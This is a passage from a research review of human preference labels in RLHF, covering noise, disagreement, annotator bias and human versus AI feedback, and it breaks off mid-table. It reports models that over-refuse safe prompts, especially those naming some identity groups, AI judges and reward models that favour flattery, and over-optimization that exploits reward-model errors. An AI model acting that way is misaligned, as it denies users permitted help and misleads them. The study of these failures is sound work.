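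The right response to annotator disagreement depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreements that come from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and recording and studying those that come from annotators' beliefs and experiences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that discarding every disagreement as an error erases real differences in values, and asks developers to publish each annotator's labels. Most public datasets contain only the combined label, so readers can't distinguish a two-to-one split from a unanimous vote.

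This loss of information affects reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that they favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem. An alternative reward model predicted both an average score and how much people's scores would vary. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as a standard reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one strongly disputed pair and one agreed pair, it identified the disputed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model and 50% for guessing.

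### What random errors do to scores

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. A is then recorded as the winner if the annotator prefers A and the label is not flipped, or if the annotator prefers B and the label is flipped.

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the observed rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that fits a given rate is the logarithm of the odds. Errors therefore reduce the gap from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, a drop of about 60%, although A still has the higher score.

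The same formula can be written as

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the observed preference rate stays on the same side of 50% as the true rate, so the ranking of the two responses doesn't change. When half are flipped (ε = 0.5), the labels contain no information.

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most when preferences are strong. With a quarter of labels flipped, no answer can win more than 75% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed log 3, or 1.10. If 99% of people prefer A, the true gap is 4.60 and the fitted gap is 1.07, not much more than the 0.85 for a 90% preference. The reward model can still rank the answers correctly, but its scores barely distinguish a large improvement from a moderate one. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps also carry less weight relative to the penalty for drift. Lowering β, the penalty's weight, would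 offset the overall shrinkage but would not restore the difference between strong and moderate preferences.

More data can compensate for random errors when the goal is to rank responses. For a close pair, an error rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed to identify the better response by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 4 when ε is 0.25 and 25 when it is 0.4. Developers rarely buy that many labels for one pair, but a reward model learns patterns across many pairs, so random errors partly cancel out. The reward model can even become more reliable than its annotators. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

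### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose B is longer, and annotators choose the longer answer without reading in a share ε of cases. A wins only when they read both answers and prefer A:

observed rate = (1 − ε)p

With ε = 0.25, a 90% preference for A becomes 67.5%, so the reward model still learns that A is better. A 60% preference becomes 45%, so the model learns that B is better. The order reverses whenever the majority preferring A is smaller than two-thirds, and extra labels then make the model more confident in the wrong order.

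Combining several judgments has the same limitation. If each pair has a right answer and annotators make random errors 25% of the time, the majority of three is wrong only 16% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But in the longer-answer example, where A wins 45% of single labels, a majority of three would choose A only 43% of the time.

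### Experiments that add errors

Several teams have deliberately flipped labels and retrained models on them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) used four preference datasets and four starting models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies.

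A percentage of the best accuracy can be misleading, though. If a reward model's best accuracy is 65%, random guessing, at 50%, would still keep 77% of it. The lowest result, 78.9% for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, may therefore be close to guessing. Predictions also moved towards 0.5 faster for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than for the other datasets. Shen and colleagues take this as a possible sign that HH-RLHF had more errors to begin with. Another possible reason is that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be more alike.

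Wu measured the score gap directly by training two reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. The formula predicts that a 90% preference loses half its gap when 19% of labels are flipped, and a nearly even one at 25%. The larger model's gap shrank more slowly than that, so real training follows the formula only roughly. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so accuracy was a poor indicator of the damage. Confident wrong predictions did not become more common, but confident correct ones fell from 39% of the test pairs to almost none when half of the labels were flipped.

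Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and vanished at 50%. Yet even the reward model trained with half its labels flipped gave its picks higher scores the more answers it had to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought that selection was working.

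*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. This does less harm, because a random label is often right by luck. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, to 75.7% with half replaced, and to 53.2%, close to chance, with all replaced.

The effect on a finished language model can be larger. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so they knew which labels were wrong. A 770-million-parameter model wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers added errors to the labels before tuning it with DPO. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the tuned model's answers beat those of the starting model. Adding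 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Tuning still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but did harm at 50%. These results come from small models with a reward model as the judge, so the thresholds may not carry over to current models.

Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. But in Wu's experiment, flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. An important difference is that the labels on close pairs were at worst random in Gao and colleagues' tests, whereas Wu reversed every one. This fits the derivation, in which random labels weaken the signal but consistent reversals make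 the model learn the wrong order.

### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Gao and colleagues also tried to repair the data by filtering out low-confidence pairs. Keeping only pairs with a confidence of at least about 0.8 removed more than half the data but still improved the tuned model when the errors were concentrated on close pairs. It did not help when errors were evenly spread, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate as the full set. Very strict filtering hurt in every case because it left too little data. The researchers calculated confidence from the same reward model that determined which answers were correct, and a real developer does not have such a model.

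A developer can instead flip labels that contradict a trained reward model's scores. *RLTHF* (2025) did this for 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarization dataset. With the original labels, DPO produced models that beat their starting model 51.0% and 59.4% of the time, respectively, so it barely helped on HH-RLHF. Flipping the labels raised both win rates. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength made a reward model worse, and flipping their labels made it better.

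This seems to contradict Wu, who found that flipping the labels on pairs with the smallest gaps did great damage. The results probably differ because the repairs targeted labels that conflicted with the reward models' scores, while Wu targeted pairs whose answers were hard to tell apart. Flipping disputed labels can also introduce errors, since a reward model biased towards long answers would flip correct labels from annotators who preferred short ones.

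Removing annotators is a cruder approach. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that excluding annotators with low agreement rates did not help. This is consistent with the formula if those annotators were still right more than half the time, because their labels would then contain some information.

Another approach keeps all the labels and changes the loss. If a developer knows that 25% of labels are flipped, it can adjust the loss so that a response with an observed preference rate of 0.70 gets a score that reflects the true rate of 0.90. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares several noise-resistant methods with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real errors are concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts, so applying a single error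 rate to the whole dataset miscorrects many pairs.

### The gap on hard chat comparisons

Wang, Dong and colleagues measured the gap between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 on hard chat comparisons in a test of four human-labelled datasets. They trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each dataset and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The benchmark's "chat" category pairs a good answer with a bad one, while "hard chat" pairs a very good answer with a good one.

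| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3% | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| HelpSteer | 93.3% | 59.7% | 66.1% |
| OpenAssistant | 91.3% | 59.2% | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 94.4% | 54.6% | 73.9% |

All four reward models did well on the easy comparisons. On the hard ones, the models trained on the three older datasets scored not far above guessing, although HH-RLHF has more than ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2.

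Noise is a plausible cause of the gap, since the first HelpSteer had one annotator per answer and HelpSteer2 had at least three. But random errors alone probably can't explain a gap of more than 20 points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing half of all labels with random ones lowered the overall RewardBench score by less than 9 points. Errors concentrated on close pairs could lower the hard chat score more.

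The datasets also differ in their answers and prompts. HelpSteer's answers came from a single model with 43 billion parameters. HelpSteer2's came from several generations of models, most of them newer, and are three times as long on average. They are closer to the good and very good answers in the test, so the reward model was trained more on the distinction it needed to make. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks such as summarizing a supplied document, while HelpSteer2's came mostly from conversations with ChatGPT.

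Wang, Dong and colleagues also credit their training method, which predicts five separate ratings instead of a single preference. This can't be the main reason, because the model trained on HelpSteer, which has the same five ratings, scored only 59.7%. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2-Preference with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss also reached 80.3%, though it started from the newer Llama 3.1. HelpSteer2 may have had a small advantage because the researchers reused its training settings for the other datasets instead of tuning them for each one. Relabelling HH-RLHF's pairs with NVIDIA's procedure and training the same model again would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

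## Repeat-judgment studies and audits: whether the labels record stable and representative preferences

Agreement studies compare annotators with each other, so they can't show whether one annotator would give the same label twice. If people often reverse their own judgments, some of the disagreement between them comes from having no settled preference to report, rather than from error or a difference of taste.

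Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common. They draw on survey research, which found decades ago that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds:

- **Non-attitude.** The annotator has no opinion and responds only because the task requires it. One participant in the PRISM survey gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
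- **Constructed preference.** The annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from one person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
- **Measurement artifact.** The score reflects inattention or confusion about the task. One annotator gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question.
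- **Genuine preference.** The annotator has a real view, which should hold across time and wording, though it may still be forming.

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences cautiously, fix the task where it causes artifacts, and train on the rest.

### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets by finding similar prompts rated by the same person. In PRISM, people scored answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers measured similarity with a model that turns text into vectors, and counted a pair as conflicting when its two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

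The PRISM figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The same table reports conflicts in only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), while a robustness check on 43,933 pairs gives 54.9%, so the median probably comes from the larger set. But the search matched ratings by prompt, and PRISM showed people up to four different answers to each opening prompt. Someone who gave a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 would then seem to contradict themselves. Four answers make six pairs, so 1,500 people with six conversations each could produce up to 54,000 such pairs, enough to account for the whole larger set.

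Of the 136 conflicts, only 65 involved the same answer, and only 44 of those involved the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they examined only conflicts, so the 57% does not estimate the share of non-attitudes among labels in general.

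Some of the 44 may not be repeat judgments. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. One of the repeated replies mentions investment tips from earlier in the conversation, so it probably did not appear in two separate conversations. Four of the nine published PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, which might mean the participant left the slider in the middle.

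The PluriHarms evidence is better because the researchers read all seven pairs of prompts and judged what differed. Three pairs made the same request in different words. People's two scores were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's "boron control systems" and 0 to a request for a plan that manipulated its "boron levels". But annotators on average scored the first prompt 15 points higher, so many may have seen a real difference.

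In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, and 7.9% of responses reversed that order by more than 15 points. The 36.7% conflict figure also includes gaps in the expected direction if they are large enough, even though such gaps are reasonable for these pairs.

### Whether dropping inconsistent annotators improves the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, calculated for each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

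inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's scores

The measure can penalize people for noticing differences within a theme. Someone who gives every prompt about weapons a 90 counts as consistent. Someone who gives 95 to a request for bomb instructions and 10 to a question about a museum's cannons has a higher ratio and so counts as less consistent, although they may have read more carefully.

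The more consistent half of annotators scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the labels towards leniency, but the same gap could appear if strict annotators judged prompts by topic. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Dropping a random half would also flip some close cases, so these counts need to be compared with that baseline. The simulations show that the choice of annotators can change the verdict, but not that the excluded annotators had no real preferences. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

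Both datasets also use scores, while most preference training uses comparisons. Comparisons may be more stable, because someone who feels more generous one day would raise both answers' scores and still pick the same winner. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found in a three-day repeat test that close comparisons can be unstable too. Developers could measure the stability of their own labels by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

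### Explaining a choice one did not make

Wu tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty online participants chose the better of two answers from HH-RLHF and then explained their choice on a new page. In a fifth of trials, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four they were shown. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

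The unnoticed swaps cast doubt on the reasons annotators write for their choices, because explanations for swapped answers were similar in length and timing to explanations for real choices. NVIDIA collected written reasons for HelpSteer2 and used them as evidence of what its annotators valued. The swaps don't show that people would choose differently if asked again, since participants could not see both answers when they wrote their explanations. In a normal project, the original choice would also stay in the data.

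Language models have a related weakness and sometimes accept a false claim about which answer they chose. When Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time, but they could still see their earlier reasoning. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

### Disagreement as a difference of values

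Many researchers see disagreement as information about people's values. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers to examine how developers define values and whose feedback they collect. PRISM, which followed from this interest, deliberately targets controversies on which people from different cultures disagree, according to Kirk and colleagues. This makes it a poor guide to how often people disagree about everyday requests.

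*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a question can have several valid answers and that choosing one winner hides the rest. For example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers divided 107 prompts, each with three answers, among 20 Malaysians. Three people judged each prompt and could accept any number of its answers. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had majority support, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of that prompt's judges accepted.

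That figure alone is not evidence of shared cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each judgment were an independent random draw with this probability of acceptance, a majority of three people would accept an answer 72% of the time. At least two of the three answers would then win a majority for 80% of prompts, almost the same as the observed 79%. The participants' written justifications are better evidence. Chua and colleagues found that they gave coherent local, practical and cultural reasons for accepting the discarded answers.

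A reward model can also keep the less popular answer in play by giving it a score close to that of the more popular one. If people choose two answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both answers the same score. Minority preferences are lost to a greater extent when most annotators share one view, because reinforcement learning then favours the majority's answer for everyone.

Repeat judgments could help settle this dispute. If people keep their own answers over time but differ from one another, the disagreement probably reflects their values or how they understand the task. If they often change their answers, they hold no stable value that averaging over more people could reveal. Chua and colleagues did not collect repeat judgments, and Ghafouri and colleagues had few clean ones, so neither study shows how much of the disagreement is of each kind. Repeat judgments also cannot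 separate differences in values from differences in how people understand the task, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "kind" and one who always reads it as "informative" would both look perfectly stable.

### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined how well three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating 360 answers from language models to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model wrote it.

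The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities and was 0.269 overall, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum for fair agreement. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was −0.203, worse than chance, for "boundaries", or how clearly the answer stated an AI's limits. Raters disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

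Interviews suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed despite their expertise. The first psychiatrist began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third emphasized cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the model said it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. The first was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy, and gave an average boundaries score of 3.8. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of such ratings does not represent anyone's clinical judgment.

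These figures probably overstate the problem for preference pairs. Both measures count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a psychiatrist who always scores one point lower than a colleague would still choose the same winner. A large gap between the experts' average scores can also make alpha negative, even if they didn't rank the answers in opposite orders. With only three raters, the study can't separate differences in clinical philosophy from differences in personal strictness. Requiring every answer to identify itself as coming from an AI would make the boundaries ratings more consistent, but only by imposing one expert's standard on the others.

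### Biases towards length, lists and flattery

Annotators can also agree for poor reasons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that may win approval without improving an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to write two versions of each answer that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data.

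On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%, and lowest for lists, at about 15%. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' (+0.36).

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list-style formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but Skywork's mix also includes pairs labelled by models. Answers with lists may sometimes be better, because lists can make an answer clearer.

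Training can greatly amplify a moderate preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a score bonus of log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. The optimal model under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(bonus/β), which is about 600 when β is 0.1. If nothing else affected the score, a model that used lists in 10% of its answers before training would use them in almost 99% afterward.

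**Length.** The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of the controlled comparisons. Wu found that label errors make reward models rely more on length. Flipping half the labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.39. Length also predicts people's choices in older data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that being "longer and more detailed" was among the strongest predictors of the preferred comment in the Stanford Human Preferences data from Reddit. For HH-RLHF, the strongest predictors included educational content and clear sections.

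**Flattery.** *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that agreement with the user's views helped predict which answer people chose. Its estimates for stated and implied agreement overlap, so the size of each effect is uncertain. AI judges may favour flattery more than people do. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about 50%.

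**Order and tone.** HelpSteer2's slight lean towards the second answer may come from a habit of favouring one position. Wu cites an experiment in which shoppers chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason. Randomizing the order of answers stops such a habit from favouring one model or style, though it does not remove the habit. The effect of a confident tone is harder to assess because none of these studies isolates it. Jargon is the closest feature they measured, and its small advantage in the training data is weak evidence about confidence in plain language.

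Corrections have had partial success. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature was always labeled as worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose that version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead changed the training loss to penalize correlations between the score and features such as length or tone. They report better accuracy on data unlike the training set. Both methods need a developer to decide which features are undesirable, and a strong penalty on length could also lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are more complete.

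### How results depend on who is asked

Most preference datasets reflect a narrow group, such as HH-RLHF's few US crowdworkers or the software developers on Chatbot Arena. The majority preference can reverse when annotators come from a different population. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split almost evenly, 49% to 48%, between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and treating all races and religions equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. A company that recruited annotators from only one of these two groups would find a clear majority, but the position it favored would depend on which group the company chose.

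Differences between existing datasets are harder to interpret because their prompts and answers differ as well as their annotators. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref, and found that annotators in PRISM and MultiPref favoured politer answers but Arena's voters did not. Arena's voters also had roughly no preference for less harmful answers. However, structured formatting was relevant in 71% of Arena's comparisons and only 20% of PRISM's, where the researchers had asked for short answers. Isolating the effect of population would require different groups to judge the same pairs, as Community Alignment allows for some of its prompts.

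Demographics seem to help little in identifying unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, gender, education, income, politics and several psychological measures predicted inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms annotators, and found only very small effects. Groups could still differ in their opinions, because this test measured only consistency.

### What HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels contain

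Labels can also mislead when all the available answers are bad. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations marked as "chosen" in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. They classified each one by how the model had responded:

| Chosen conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses or explains the harm | 11.8% |
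| Unhelpful: the model misunderstands, repeats the request or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model complies or expresses a harmful view | 43.7% |

The last group is large partly because Anthropic's workers marked the more harmful of two answers, so "chosen" only means less harmful than the alternative. Their ideas of harm also varied widely, from questions about violent crime to one about what the model would write with alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgment.

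They then used DPO to train three older models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on different parts of the dataset. They chose models with little earlier safety training so that any new behaviour would come from HH-RLHF. After training on the helpfulness half alone, GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. Of the other two models, one refused 44% of unsafe prompts and 16% of safe ones, and the other refused 63% and 26%. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model says it did not understand. Some of the counted refusals may therefore be expressions of confusion that the models learned from the chosen answers.

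Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Among safe prompts about discrimination, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the data, while "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness half, so a model may learn to associate some groups with danger. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 Large and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but did not lower them for Pythia. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models.

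### Annotators who use language models

People paid to label data may have a language model make the judgment for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to write text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research site Prolific said they used such models for open-ended questions. These figures come from different populations and methods, so they do not show whether use has changed.

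Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs that workers used language models. This doesn't show how many workers or answers were involved, and some of the other 56 researchers may have missed the signs. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had seen them. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each reported by 64% of those who had noticed use. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

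These figures cover written text, not how often annotators let a model choose between two answers. That would be harder to detect, because a click has no writing style. Among the researchers who had seen language-model use and taken precautions, 68% had warned workers against it and 32% had disabled copying and pasting, but neither precaution would stop someone from photographing the screen. Asking for a written reason gives the buyer text to inspect, but a model can write that too. A buyer could also test whether an annotator's choices match a popular model's more closely than other people's do, though a careful annotator might agree with the model for good reasons.

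## Training experiments: human labels against labels given by models

A language model can usually label a preference pair for a small fraction of what a person costs, so buying human labels makes sense only if they produce a better model. Researchers test this by training the same model once on human labels and once on AI labels, then comparing the results. The results depend heavily on how good the human labels are, and some of the most successful recent projects combine human and AI labels.

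### How AI feedback is produced: UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a large open dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built it in four steps:

1. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including ShareGPT.
2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and collected an answer from each. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.
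3. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. It saw all four answers at once, which helped it apply one standard to them.
4. Averaging the four scores gives each answer a single number, and a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt form a preference pair.

An answer with scores of 5, 4, 5 and 4 averages 4.5, so it becomes the chosen answer when paired with one that averages 3.75. Each prompt has four answers, which make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 pairs across all prompts. The dataset has 340,025 pairs, probably because some answers tied.

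Cui and colleagues then tested how well these labels predict human choices. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer that people preferred in 66.8% of pairs, on average across four human-labelled datasets. Adding the training data of three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0%. On the fourth, from OpenAI's question-answering project WebGPT, accuracy barely changed (65.1% to 65.2%). The reward model therefore learned about those particular prompts and annotators from the human data, with little sign of a more general benefit.

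### The first controlled comparisons

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* is still one of the cleanest comparisons because people judged the finished models. Google's researchers had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel pairs that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train the smallest PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning, and asked people to rank the results.

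| Task | Measure | SFT only | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | preferred to the SFT model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | preferred to the SFT model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people liked both models about equally. Training on both kinds of labels was no better than training on human labels alone. For summarization, a labelling model the same size as the one being trained worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 68%.

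The large advantage on harmlessness reflects weaknesses in the human labels as much as the quality of the AI labels. The human labels came from HH-RLHF, where both answers were often bad, and they recorded only a winner. Each AI label contained more information because it recorded the probabilities that PaLM 2 gave to the two answers, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether training methods developed with AI feedback would also work with human feedback. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 65% of pairs, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But its labels varied less than people's, so training on them could give different results from training on human labels, particularly on over-optimization, where a model learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes. The researchers therefore simulated 13 annotators, using several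 models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

With this noise added, eleven methods ranked in nearly the same order as they did with human labels and human judges. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, and 0.94 when Dubois and colleagues counted only the models they had trained themselves. This is good evidence that AI feedback can identify the better training method. It does not show that models trained on AI feedback are as good as those trained on human labels, which they did not set out to test.

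### Datasets compared with one training procedure

For a broader but less controlled comparison, the company Skywork trained a reward model in the same way on each of dozens of public preference datasets in its work on *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The table shows accuracy on a test of real human preferences, on a test with objectively correct answers, and on average across seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Source of labels | Human preferences | Correctness | Average of seven |
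|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Tülu 3 mix (8B) | GPT-4o | 63.9 | 61.4 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | paid annotators | 65.5 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | paid annotators | 61.5 | 55.9 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | visitors | 69.4 | 60.3 | 61.7 |

The best human-labelled dataset and the model-labelled datasets have similar average scores. Training on Arena's votes gave the best predictions of human preferences of any dataset tested, but a low average score. The datasets differ in size, prompts and answers as well as in who labelled them, so the table can't isolate the effect of the labels. But it suggests that human labels have no general advantage, and that their clearest benefit is in predicting what people like.

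### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

If a model labels most pairs correctly, a developer can save human effort for the rest. The difficulty is finding the wrong labels without checking all of them. *RLTHF*, from Microsoft, uses a reward model for this:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. If it gives the chosen answer a much higher score, the label is probably right. If it prefers the rejected answer, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.
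3. The method flips the labels that conflict most strongly and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, along with the model labels that looked safest. The cycle then starts again.
5. After about five rounds on a quarter of the data, the last reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

People labeled 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged how often each tuned model beat the SFT model it started from.

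| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
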